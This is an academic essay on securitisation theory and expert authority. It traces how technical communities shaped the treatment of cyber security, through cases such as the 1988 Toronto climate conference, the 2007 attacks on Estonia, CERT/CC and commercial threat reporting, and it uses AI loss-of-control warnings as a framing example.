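# Expert authority in the securitisation of AI: how security institutions defer to technical communities

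## Securitisation theory and the authority to name a threat

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside normal politics. The political scientist Ole Wæver developed the idea from the late 1980s, and scholars of international relations have since applied it to subjects as different as ethnic conflict and HIV/AIDS. Artificial intelligence is a later candidate for securitisation. Hobson and Corry noted in *Existential security* (2023) that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met AI industry leaders to discuss existential risks, meaning dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects.

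Officials who receive warnings of this kind can seldom check them. Suppose researchers tell a defence minister that a new AI model can break into well-protected military networks or might escape human oversight. She cannot repeat their tests and may not know which tests would settle the matter. By the time her ministry has trained people who do, developers may have released another model. She still has to decide whether to spend money, restrict the technology or alert allies.

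Haas (1992), in the introduction to a journal issue on experts and international policy, asked how decision makers work out their state's interests when they do not understand the technical side of a problem. Mostly they rely on a technical community, the researchers, engineers and evaluators who know the technology. Much of this reliance is deference, which means adopting a judgement because of who made it, without being able to assess the reasons.

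### How an issue becomes a security issue

In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver started from the philosopher John L. Austin's observation that some sentences perform an act. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, and people place bets and name ships in the same way. Wæver treated "security" as a word of this type. A representative of the state who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special area of politics and claims a right to use whatever means will stop it. The claim is strong because if the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, every other question on its agenda becomes irrelevant.

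Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde built this idea into a framework in *Security* (1998). Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. A securitising actor declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing in need of protection. The referent object is often a state, but it may be a nation or an ecosystem. The declaration is called a securitising move. It succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it firmly enough to tolerate extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or conscription, that break rules the actor would otherwise have to obey.

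A 1988 climate conference in Toronto shows how the parts fit together. The greenhouse effect had been known since the nineteenth century, and a study group of the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3°C, ±1.5°C. The Toronto meeting produced no new estimate, but according to *Second Only to Nuclear War* (Allan, 2017), the scientists described the danger in a new way. They were the securitising actors, human life was the referent object, and the existential threat was climate change with consequences "second only to a global nuclear war". Governments, the audience, responded by creating the institutions that still organise climate policy, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but strong international action did not follow. By the standard of the 1998 book, the scientists made a securitising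 move but the securitisation failed.

They did get climate change onto the agenda. The Copenhagen School places public issues on a range from non-politicised through politicised to securitised. A non-politicised issue is one that the state does not deal with and that nobody debates in public. A politicised issue is part of public policy and requires government decisions and money. Once an issue is securitised, officials stop debating it as a political question, handle it at speed and may break normal legal and social rules. After Toronto, climate change was politicised but not securitised. Buzan and colleagues held that environmental problems in general had stayed at that stage, at least at the global level, though the University of Tübingen's *Securitisation and the Environment* records that other scholars dispute this.

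In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Hansen and Nissenbaum objected that the non-politicised category is nearly empty, since governments regulate virtually every public issue. They proposed keeping the label for issues that attract little political or media attention and are managed by consensus and technical rules. This change is useful for studying technology because it allows for the role of experts in non-politicised issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum also found a role for experts in securitised issues through technification, which means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve.

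De Wilde calls securitisation a stronger form of politicisation because it puts an issue at the top of the political agenda, yet securitisation is also supposed to take the issue out of political debate. Both can be true if officials give the issue more attention but allow less argument about it. This is one reason Wæver doubted that calling a problem a security problem is always an improvement. He called the return from emergency treatment to ordinary politics desecuritisation.

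Securitisation theory explains how an audience comes to accept a threat, not whether the threat is real. Austin had argued that a promise or a bet is neither true nor false, but succeeds or fails depending on the circumstances. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, points out that when Wæver applied this idea to security, he shifted attention from whether a claimed threat exists to what happens because someone claims it. Whether an alarm succeeds therefore does not show whether it is well founded. The failure at Toronto, for example, was no evidence against climate science. Similarly, a scholar who traces how a ministry came to fear loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control, has neither confirmed nor debunked the fear. The minister, unlike the scholar, cannot set aside the question of whether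 the fear is justified.

### Authority of office and epistemic authority

The same warning has different effects depending on who gives it. Buzan and colleagues listed three conditions that help a securitising move succeed. First, the speaker has to follow the "grammar" of security by telling a story with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. Second, it helps if the alleged threat has features that people already associate with danger. Third, the speaker needs a position of authority in relation to the audience. They add that some actors hold positions of power because they are "generally accepted voices of security". Wæver had written more bluntly in 1995 that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it to be one.

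Wæver had authority of office in mind. A minister has it for as long as she holds her post, whatever she knows. It allows her to commit money and forces, classify documents, and ask a parliament for emergency powers. Epistemic authority is the standing to have one's statements accepted as knowledge by people who cannot check them. A scientist earns it through training, a record of results and the recognition of other scientists, but it carries no power to give orders. Haas cites the sociologists Barry Barnes and David Edge, who wrote in 1982 that anyone who hopes for wide trust as an interpreter of nature "needs a license from the scientific community". Colleagues can withdraw that licence, whereas a minister who is wrong about a technology may well keep her job.

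When a threat is a familiar military one, one person may hold both kinds of authority. A general who warns of an armoured build-up on the border has rank and also knows about tanks. When few people in government understand a technology, the engineers who know what it can do lack the authority to invoke an emergency, which rests with officials who don't have that knowledge. Buzan and colleagues found something similar in environmental politics, where a scientific agenda ran alongside the political one and scientific argument shaped the debate. They did not explain how scientists move from one agenda to the other, and Allan wrote his study of Toronto partly to fill that gap.

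Stritzel thinks the Copenhagen School's notion of authority is too thin, because it reduces a speaker's power to reputation at the moment of speaking and so misses influence exerted beforehand or out of sight. His example is organised crime in the United States, which officials and the entertainment industry together built up into a major national threat from the early 1950s to the late 1960s. The main securitising actor was the Federal Bureau of Narcotics. For much of that time it worked in the background, shaping information flows it largely controlled, while the better-respected FBI was more visible to the public. Someone who studied only the public speeches would misjudge who defined the threat. The same caution applies when a minister gives a speech based on a briefing written by specialists.

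He also complains that in real cases it is often hard to tell which audience matters, or when it has been persuaded. For technical threats, treating persuasion as a sequence removes part of this difficulty. Experts first try to persuade an audience of officials. Officials who accept the warning become securitising actors themselves and take it to a cabinet, a legislature or the public, adding the authority of their office to that of the experts. Each audience has to accept the warning, which may change from one stage to the next.

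Theorists also disagree about where a speaker's authority comes from. Wæver, following the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler, held that a successful speech act can create the speaker's authority. Stritzel replies that words have effect only if the speaker's existing social position already gives them weight. Allan's history suggests that each is partly right. The atmospheric scientists who spoke at Toronto in 1988 already had standing, as Stritzel would expect, but earlier warnings had helped to build it. Earlier in the decade, some of their colleagues had warned that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", and the astronomer Carl Sagan had spoken of a real danger of human extinction. Those controversies gave scientists practice in presenting the atmosphere as a matter of survival.

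### Epistemic communities and uncertainty

Securitisation theory does little to explain why an official would listen to a scientist. The best-known answer is Haas's concept of an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. They need not be natural scientists, though Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research looked only at groups of scientists. Researchers who disagree about the causes of a danger, or about what would count as evidence for it, may belong to one technical community without forming an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

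Policymakers turn to such experts when they are uncertain. Haas borrows his definition of uncertainty from the political scientist Alexander George, under which actors are uncertain when they must choose without adequate information about the situation, or without the general knowledge needed to judge where different courses of action lead. An official in this position needs experts to interpret how some physical or social process works and what is likely to happen if the government intervenes. More raw data, or guesses about what a rival state intends, will not help her. Policymakers do not always notice how little they understand, so it often takes a crisis to make them ask. A crisis also makes political calculation harder, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which policy will keep them in power.

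By the time Haas wrote, governments had been hiring specialists for decades. The US federal government's scientific and technical staff grew from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983, but Haas reports that studies of science policy had found scientists' influence to be slight and short-lived at best. Leaders who delegate a question generally expect to stay in control of the answer, and when experts split into camps, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Some contributors to Haas's journal issue assumed that leaders in a crisis will follow whoever offers credible technical advice, while others assumed that leaders follow advice only where it serves ends they already have. Haas allows for both, but adds that leaders who do not know where their political interest lies may defer more than the second view predicts, and may go on deferring after the crisis has passed.

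Allan presents Toronto as a challenge to the idea that experts gain influence by reducing uncertainty, since the scientists of 1988 stressed how uncertain, and how possibly catastrophic, the consequences of warming were. This is a good objection to the simpler versions of Haas's theory, in which officials defer to experts because experts give them a calculated risk. It is weaker against Haas himself, who allowed that an epistemic community's own findings can create the shock that makes policymakers seek advice. If both arguments are right, experts can raise the alarm and then supply the guidance it makes necessary, so officials who depend on the same people for both have reason to want a second opinion.

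### When the referent object is humanity

Wæver's original theory was about states, and in 1995 he denied that "international security" existed as a concept with a tradition behind it. Claims on behalf of all humanity fit badly into this theory. The Copenhagen School at first expected such claims to be rare, because a speaker who addresses the whole world has trouble finding an audience able to accept or refuse the claim. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation above the level of states and similar political units. Its referent object, the thing to be protected, can be the planet or humanity. The form that seeks to protect humanity is the one relevant to warnings about human extinction or loss of control over AI.

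The international relations scholar Nathan Sears argued in 2020 that the logic of security stays the same whatever the referent object. Hobson and Corry doubt this. They define a threat as direct and looming, whereas a risk concerns the conditions that might make some future harm possible. Governments that treat risks as threats could find grounds for emergency measures almost anywhere and at any time. Hobson and Corry also worry about who gets to speak for humanity and choose how to protect it. No office can declare an emergency for the species the way a government can for its own country. People who warn on humanity's behalf must therefore rely heavily on epistemic authority, while states keep the power to act on the warning and may pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

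## Technification: how a threat is handed to technical experts

Hansen and Nissenbaum developed the idea of technification by asking how computer security, long a concern of engineers, became a concern of defence ministries. Computer scientists mostly treat security as the practical work of making programs with few serious bugs and systems that are hard for outsiders to break into. This work requires no emergency powers. But in 1991 *Computers at Risk*, a report by an American scientific board, warned that a terrorist might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe "cyber security" as computer security plus securitisation.

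The Copenhagen School had considered such warnings in 1998 and set them aside. Buzan and colleagues thought the Pentagon was trying to securitise hacking, but that the issue had no cascading effects on other areas of security. By 2009 the United States had a national strategy for cyberspace and NATO was backing a cyber defence centre in Estonia, so Hansen and Nissenbaum judged that the securitisation had succeeded. They argued that cyber security now formed a sector, the Copenhagen School's name for an area of security with its own typical threats and referent objects, alongside the existing military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. The interplay of hypersecuritisation, everyday security practices and technification gave the new sector its character.

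### Three forms of cyber securitisation

Hypersecuritisation is securitisation built on a scenario of instant, cascading disaster that has not yet happened. For example, in 1996 the research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which Russians looted Western banks electronically, viruses caused plane and train crashes, and airbases lost power. Buzan introduced the term to mean a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because anyone who calls a threat exaggerated is claiming to know how serious it really is.

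During the Cold War, people who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but those who warned of cyber war had no such precedent and relied on analogy, speaking of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Without a precedent, they can be accused of raising false alarms. But the possible loss is so large that ignoring them looks reckless, and sceptics cannot show that the disaster is impossible.

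Everyday security practices draw on people's own experiences, such as credit card fraud or an infected email. In June 2007, 20,000 Danes did not receive their medicines because a server at the national medicines agency had broken down. Such experiences make the large disaster easier to believe in. RAND's bank robbery sounds more plausible to someone whose own card has been used by a thief. These experiences also make computer owners both partners and suspects, since an attacker can use a careless owner's machine without the owner noticing. FBI officials suggested licences for computer owners, similar to driving licences.

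Technification leaves an issue to technical experts and treats its aims as politically neutral. It supports both of the other forms. Experts can make the disaster scenario more believable by explaining how a failure would spread through a network, and they can show computer owners why a weak password matters to the country. The disaster scenario also makes experts indispensable, because if so much depends on the network, amateurs should not be in charge of it.

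### How experts gain the right to speak about the unknown

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a cyberattack could black out her country for a month. She could study past invasions to assess the threat of a new one, but she has no past case of such a cyberattack, so she must ask people who understand the systems what might happen. Studying the subject herself would help little, because it is daunting even for security scholars, as Hansen and Nissenbaum point out, and attackers keep changing their methods.

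Computer scientists disagree about how likely different attacks are, and an outsider cannot settle the matter by looking at the evidence, because armed forces and companies keep much of it secret. Someone may also have inflated or played down the damage estimates for strategic reasons. This may make her trust the experts less, but she still has nobody else to ask.

As a result, experts acquire authority over questions that nobody has tested. An engineer who finds a flaw in a power station's software can speak with authority about the flaw. But whether a hostile government would exploit it and how people would behave in a blackout are questions about foreign policy and society. An audience that cannot tell the engineering from the rest may accept the whole warning because of its technical part.

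Experts who give such warnings have become securitising actors. According to Hansen and Nissenbaum, they do not look like it, because the public distinguishes their technical knowledge from the "politicking" of politicians. Thumfart (2022), however, links inflated cyber threats partly to public and private security experts' interest in more wealth or power. One specialist told Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity* (2018), that some businesses and parts of government had grown sceptical of the catastrophes described in vendors' promotional material.

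Politicians do not always repeat what the experts believe. The 2003 US cyberspace strategy drew on computer scientists' warnings, but it described a future in which computer systems would be as dependable as turning on the lights or the water. Computer scientists had consistently stressed that such systems are inherently unpredictable and that better engineering would not remove the danger.

### Why a technical issue remains political

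Someone has to decide what to protect a network from, and the answer favours some people over others. Yet *Cybersecurity Research Meets Science and Technology Studies* (Dunn Cavelty, 2018) finds that network technologies are mainly seen as "apolitical, flawed, material objects". In the American debate, copyright owners wanted protection from file sharing, and companies wanted the authorities to prosecute cybercrime harder and to curb anonymity online. Intelligence agencies wanted to search private data for terrorists, which civil liberties groups opposed. Technical language makes these ordinary political conflicts hard to see.

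Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that technification can hide the political roots of a securitisation. A government that openly declares an emergency draws attention to what it does in the name of security, and its critics know what to attack. If it presents the same measures as technical necessities, critics first have to show that the measures are open to debate. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore describe cyber securitisation as a double move out of politics, in which an issue becomes both a matter of security and a matter for specialists.

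Making an issue technical therefore does not desecuritise it, even if the alarm dies down. A government might stop talking about cyber war and give the subject to an engineering agency, which quietly writes rules on what internet providers must record about their customers. Nobody would then invoke an existential threat, but the issue would not return to public debate either, since few people would know the rules existed. On Hansen and Nissenbaum's revised version of the scale from non-politicised to securitised, the issue would have moved from securitised past politicised to non-politicised.

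Experts do not have this standing in every field. Environmental campaigners also claim that the planet is at stake and that the damage would be irreversible. But environmental damage usually builds up slowly, which leaves time for politics, and campaigners can show pictures of melting ice caps and dead forests. Hansen and Nissenbaum add that people expect the public to know more about the environment than about computer networks, and that repeated disputes over evidence have made the public see some environmental experts as political actors. In their view, the difference comes from the history of public debate and could change. They do not think that computer science is inherently more technical or less political.

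Public quarrels keep an issue open to people without technical training, but they also make it easier to dismiss a sound finding as partisan. Technification is a problem because it removes choices from debate, and treating every expert as a partisan would not return the right choices to it.

### Estonia in 2007

Hansen and Nissenbaum tested their theory on a single case. On 27 April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Many ethnic Russians in Estonia took this as an attack on their standing in the country, while many ethnic Estonians saw the memorial as a relic of occupation. During the riots that followed, police arrested 1,300 people, about 100 people were injured and one died.

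Within hours, attackers also began to flood Estonian websites with more traffic than they could handle, a method known as denial of service. Mail & Guardian's *Russia accused of cyberwar to disable Estonia* (2007) listed the targets: the presidency, parliament, almost all ministries, political parties, two of the biggest banks and three of the six big news organisations. The attacks peaked around 3 May, returned on 8 and 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and came back the following week. Vandals also posted a fake apology from the prime minister and added a Hitler moustache to his photograph. The Estonians defended themselves mainly by blocking foreign visitors to the sites so that people inside the country could still use them.

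Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, called the 2007 cyber attacks on his country "a national security situation", and the *New York Times* wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. Press reports relied heavily on computer experts, who supplied impressive figures. The attacks reportedly came from about 50 countries, and the attackers were said to have infected up to a quarter of the world's computers. Aaviksoo spoke of nearly a million hijacked machines. CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)* gives his figure alongside measurements by the security company Arbor Networks, in which the largest attacks reached 90 megabits a second and lasted up to ten hours. Both figures may be correct, but the number of hijacked machines describes the attackers' resources, whereas Arbor measured what hit Estonia, and only someone with technical knowledge would know which to ask for.

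People wanted technical experts to say who was responsible for the cyber attacks on Estonia. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Estonia cites Russia in mass cyber attacks* (2007) reported that Estonian officials had traced some attackers to internet addresses belonging to the Russian presidential administration. Russian officials replied that hackers could have misused those addresses to damage relations between the two countries. Later attacks came through botnets, which are networks of infected, remotely controlled computers, so an attacking machine's address was little help in identifying who had ordered the attack. Russian-language forums also carried instructions that any volunteer could follow. According to ITPro's *DDoS attacks on Estonia "not from Kremlin"*, Arbor's data suggested a loose federation of separate attacks rather than a single government agency.

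Specialists disagreed about whether anyone could establish who was behind the attacks. A NATO official told reporters that the alliance's experts and their partners could easily trace the attackers, while the Finnish expert Mikko Hyppönen thought it would be difficult to prove that the Russian state was responsible. NATO StratCom COE, a centre that studies strategic communications, later described the vast majority of the malicious traffic as Russian-language in origin, with signs of a political motive. This evidence reduces the number of plausible suspects but does not show who directed the attacks.

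Estonia's allies declined to treat the attacks as an armed attack under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which commits NATO members to collective defence. Aaviksoo conceded that no NATO defence minister would at that time define a cyberattack as a clear military action. Hansen and Nissenbaum identify two weaknesses in the Estonian case. No accepted evidence linked the attacks to the Russian state, and the attackers had not broken into the systems that run electricity, traffic or finance. It is also hard to present a bank closing its online service for an hour as an example of war. NATO StratCom COE notes that denial-of-service attacks can be very disruptive but rarely cause extensive or lasting damage.

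NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon did send cyber security teams. Over the next year NATO adopted a cyber defence policy, set up a Cyber Defence Management Authority and supported a new Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. NATO had previously concentrated on its own encrypted communications, but now took an interest in its members' open networks. Hansen and Nissenbaum count this as a partly successful securitisation.

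They see technification in the absence of the Russian-speaking minority's grievances from the government's case, as international media reported it. Estonian officials described the hackers as terrorists. With the grievances left out, the attacks became a problem for computer experts, who would design defences and trace the offenders. Burton and Lain (2020), in *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, reach a similar view from a different starting point. They regard the attacks as a product of tension between identity groups, which Estonian leaders recast as a blockade of the nation.

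This reading is persuasive about the minority but less so about the experts. Politicians made the boldest claims in 2007, and specialists supplied many of the reasons for doubt. Arbor's data weakened the case against the Kremlin, and Hyppönen observed that the Kremlin could have done much more serious damage if it had wanted to. A contributor to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Behind the Estonia Cyber Attacks* refused to call any hostile activity seen so far in cyberspace "warfare" and preferred to call it crime or espionage. Epistemic authority can therefore hold back a securitisation. Hansen and Nissenbaum also worked from press reports and policy documents, which show how often people quoted experts but not whether any government changed its mind because of them.

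### Objections to the theory

Some critics deny that cyber security is a sector. Olteanu (2024), in *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity*, argues that a sector needs its own referent objects and securitising actors. He thinks cyber security has neither, because online banking belongs to economic security and classified networks belong to military and political security. He reads Estonia the same way, because officials there were talking about Russia, a threat they already feared, using a new method of attack. Terrorism has also been successfully securitised, producing strategies and agencies, but nobody treats it as a sector.

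Olteanu is probably right that new institutions do not prove the existence of a new sector. Buzan said in a 2018 interview, which Olteanu quotes, that there was "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors" and that one could argue either side. The answer matters little for technification. Hansen and Nissenbaum claimed that experts are more privileged in cyber security than elsewhere, not that technification occurs only there, and they mention missile defence as another subject in which technicalities matter. If technification does not require a separate sector, it can also occur with AI.

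A second complaint, made by Geelen (2016) in *Cyber Securitization and Security Policy*, is that one incident is too little evidence for a general theory. Geelen compared the theory with Dutch policy from the mid-1980s to the early 2010s and found that the policy came to match it only gradually. Dunn Cavelty and Egloff (2021), in *Hyper‐Securitization, Everyday Security Practice and Technification*, have since applied the three forms to Switzerland. The premise that no past case exists has also weakened. Hackers have attacked Ukrainian power grids, and in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, spread to about 150 countries. Officials can now study these real failures, although neither was the cascading collapse that the scenarios describe.

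Hansen and Nissenbaum worried mainly that technical authority makes inflated threats more credible. Lacy and Prince raise the more awkward problem that it can also hide real ones. The few people who decide what counts as safe may ignore a weakness because they want speed or low costs, and outsiders will not know. Lacy and Prince call this "organized irresponsibility", a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, and describe it as a kind of desecuritisation inside the technical zone. British hospital trusts, for example, had failed to follow security recommendations before the WannaCry attack, which led the health service to cancel 6,900 appointments.

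They admit that the fear may be overstated. The unfollowed recommendation is weak evidence for it, since the experts had given the right advice. But their broader point holds. They sort opinion on cyber security into catastrophists, who expect a digital disaster, realists, who see a costly nuisance, and techno-optimists, who trust in technical progress and worry more about state surveillance. One expert told them he felt like a catastrophist in one organisation and an optimist in another. If one person's outlook can change with the workplace, a minister who consults a single institution may mistake its outlook for technical fact.

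The Year 2000 bug shows how hard it is to tell an inflated threat from a real one, even afterwards. Governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars in case computers misread the new date, and very little went wrong. Burton and Lain treat the episode as an overreaction, but the outcome would have been the same if the danger was real and the repairs worked. The public would have to rely on the engineers again to find out which explanation is right.

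### How to recognise technification

Technification explains little if it covers every minister who asks an engineer for help. Schwarz (2016), in *The Securitization of Cyberspace through Technification*, comes close to using the concept this broadly when he writes that people rarely question technical experts on cyber security because they treat the experts as extensions of the technology. But his own literature survey includes several scholars who think the danger of cyber war is overstated. A chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of International Cybersecurity* offers a better starting point by placing cyber security politics on a continuum between securitisation and technological routine. Technification is then a matter of degree, best judged by what officials do with an expert's answer.

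President Clinton's response to a cyberattack in 2000 illustrates ordinary reliance on experts. After a fifteen-year-old in Montreal overwhelmed the websites of Yahoo, Amazon and CNN, Clinton called leading computer security specialists to the White House. A reporter asked whether this was the electronic Pearl Harbor. *"Cyberwar" in Estonia* (Schneier, 2007) quotes an account in which Clinton answered that it was an alarm, and that at Pearl Harbor the country had lost its Pacific fleet. He took technical advice from the specialists but judged the comparison with war himself. Under technification, an official would present the specialists' findings as having already decided the policy. Parliamentary hearings are a good place to look for this. When asked why a measure is necessary, a minister may explain what it will cost and who will bear the cost, or may only repeat that the experts recommend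 it.

Another test is how officials treat disagreement among specialists. Advisers usually differ, and their papers tend to say so. If the official version gives a single confident conclusion, someone has removed the dispute, and a researcher who obtains both documents can see where. It is also a sign of technification if officials describe the experts who raise the alarm as neutral but those who doubt it as political.

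Engineers are the right people to ask how a botnet works, but they have no special authority on how a government should treat a resentful minority or how much privacy its citizens should give up. If lawyers and the people affected have no say on those questions because they lack technical training, that is another sign that technical authority has spread beyond its subject.

Secrecy is harder to interpret. Officials have good reason to hide the details of an unrepaired flaw, which would help attackers, but much less reason to hide that they are choosing whether to disclose it. WannaCry used a weakness in Microsoft Windows that, as Burton and Lain recount, the US National Security Agency had known about and not disclosed. The agency was making a political decision, weighing its own ability to spy against the safety of everyone else's computers, and the public learned of it only after a leak.

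Comparing countries helps test officials' claims that the technology leaves them no alternative. Tikk, Kaska and Vihul (2010), in *International Cyber Incidents*, a study from the Tallinn centre, found that governments facing much the same technology organised cyber defence differently, some relying on the armed forces, others on the police or the market. The technology cannot have dictated all of these arrangements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that promises that AI could run much of the US federal administration disguised a political transfer of power as a technical transition.

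Estonia in 2007 is a mixed case by these tests. Specialists disagreed in public, and NATO governments kept the decision on Article 5 for themselves. But the Russian-speaking minority, whose anger had started the affair, was little heard once the affair was treated as a botnet problem.

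## How security agencies came to depend on computer security experts

The US government turned to outside computer specialists long before the 2007 attacks on Estonia. In autumn 1988 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that sponsored the early internet, asked for a study of how far the country could trust its computers. That study became the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the source of the warning about a terrorist with a keyboard. A committee of sixteen people from universities and companies wrote it. Officials from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies briefed the committee but did not sit on it.

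### Computer scientists adopt the language of national security

The committee opened *Computers at Risk* with the words "We are at risk" and went on to discuss thieves, terrorists and bombs. It conceded that it knew of no successful systematic attack on a critical American computer system, but it expected the country's luck to run out soon. Journalists took up the comparison with terrorism when the first copies appeared in December 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Experts Call for Better Computer Security* (1990) described dangers that could rival the threat from foreign terrorists.

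The recommendations were much milder than the opening. The committee wanted manufacturers to ship computers with their security features switched on. It also wanted a shared record of security incidents and a set of security principles modelled on accounting standards. None of these is an emergency measure in the Copenhagen School's sense. The computer scientists used the language of national security to win attention for better engineering and management. They wanted a private, non-profit foundation chartered by Congress to take charge of this work, not the security agencies.

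One of their reasons was that the government lacked qualified staff. According to the National Research Council, salary ceilings made it hard to attract and keep skilled computer professionals. Most of the staff at the NSA's computer security centre, which the agency had just cut back, appeared to be recent graduates with little experience of building complex systems. The civilian standards institute had too little money and relied on the NSA for technical help. The agencies' priorities were also too narrow. The report's *Executive Summary* explains that government programmes had concentrated on keeping data secret, whereas commercial users also needed records that nobody had tampered with and systems that stayed running.

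Some members of the committee stood to gain from this diagnosis, including one from Trusted Information Systems, a start-up security firm. But the committee also wrote that computer vendors had shown no leadership on security and should not control the new foundation, which a committee captured by industry would be unlikely to recommend.

### The first emergency teams

On 2 November 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread to thousands of computers and brought the internet to a halt. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of the people who respond to such incidents, describes how university computer scientists stopped it within days by phoning and emailing people they knew. Some of them wondered whether the fix they had received was itself a virus. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had created the worm and intended it as a harmless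 experiment. His father, also called Robert Morris, worked for the NSA and was one of its contacts for the *Computers at Risk* committee.

DARPA responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordinating Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. The Defense Department announced the center on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week, its manager had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the original staff had no experience in computer security. One engineer answered the phone, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to colleagues who could understand it.

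People trusted the centre before it had a record of results, presumably because DARPA and a well-known university backed it. Epistemic authority can therefore rest on an institution's reputation as well as on a scientist's own achievements. William Scherlis, who was at DARPA at the time, told Communications of the ACM that the founders also wanted the centre to be a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

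US government agencies ran nine of the eleven incident response teams that formed a network in 1990. By September 1996 the network, now called the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, had 59 members. Companies made up 39 per cent, civilian government 27 per cent, and education and research 25 per cent. Members worried that commercial teams would share less information, because they competed with one another and owed their customers confidentiality. Slayton and Clarke think this concern faded.

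Specialists also moved between organisations. Ken van Wyk, an early recruit to CERT/CC, left to help the Defense Department start its own team and later founded a consultancy. In Europe, Don Stikvoort and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski helped set up the Dutch and German academic teams before going into business. Since 2000 their companies have run Trusted Introducer, a service that checks whether a new team follows the field's accepted practices. These two private companies, supervised by the research networks' umbrella organisation, came to give European incident response teams recognition similar to what scientists need from their peers to speak as experts.

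### Why governments could not keep the knowledge to themselves

Cyberattacks are usually harder for a government to see than invasions because they often take place inside the networks of private companies, which may prefer to keep quiet about them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* reports that only about 17 per cent of attacks on communications and data networks came to the attention of law enforcement. Victims told a US presidential commission that publicity might damage their reputations, expose them to lawsuits or help their competitors. A security firm that the victim hires sees the intrusion whether or not anyone calls the police, and after a few hundred such jobs it can recognise the same attackers in different places.

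Governments tried to make up for this through partnerships with industry. *Global Cybersecurity* (Stevens, 2018) introduces a set of articles, in one of which Daniel McCarthy argues that these partnerships entrench private political power while appearing to serve the public. Another contributor, James Shires, attended cyber security conferences and concluded that their rituals make knowledge shaped by commercial interests look neutral.

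The state never became wholly dependent on outside experts, since intelligence agencies could intercept foreign communications, which no company could lawfully do. But the agencies kept much of what they learned secret, which gave governments another reason to value commercial research that they could quote in public.

### Company reports become evidence

Academics showed that outsiders could investigate state hacking. In 2009 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that an attack on the Tibetan exile government was part of a Chinese espionage campaign reaching into 103 countries. Security companies soon began publishing similar investigations. In January 2010 Google accused China of attacking it, and Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, featured the accusation prominently in a speech (Lawson, 2011, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*).

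The best-known company report appeared in February 2013, when the American firm Mandiant traced years of theft from at least 141 organisations to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. China denied the charge. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the same unit for hacking American companies. American intelligence agencies had their own ways of watching Chinese hackers, so the indictment does not show that officials learned of the unit from Mandiant. The report was useful to them because it made a detailed case public without exposing any secret source. Journalists and smaller governments had no such sources, so their acceptance of Mandiant's account was much closer to deference.

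*A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, quotes the researcher JD Work's view that policymakers and military professionals must rely heavily on commercial reporting because they have few other sources. The paper investigates what such reports leave out.

### What the companies do not report

Maschmeyer and his colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted digital threats from 2009 to 2018, 629 published by security companies and 71 by independent research centres. They coded each report for details including who the victims were, where they lived and which government was blamed. They were mainly looking for threats to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and campaigning organisations.

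Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 per cent) discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject of only 22, a secondary subject of 30 and a passing mention in the other 30. Some companies sell governments spyware for breaking into phones and computers. Only eight commercial reports tracked its use against particular targets, although the Citizen Lab had detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018. When commercial reports blamed a state for attacking civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 88 per cent of cases. The independent centres more often named other governments, including those of Mexico and Ethiopia.

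The paper attributes this pattern to the purpose of the reports. A security company publishes them free to attract customers for its paid services. Buyers cannot easily measure how well a company would protect them, so the company advertises its skill by analysing an impressive attack. An attack is most likely to get a public report if the technique is new, the victim is important and the attacker is already notorious. A simple email trick against a Tibetan charity meets none of these conditions, and the charity could not afford the company's services.

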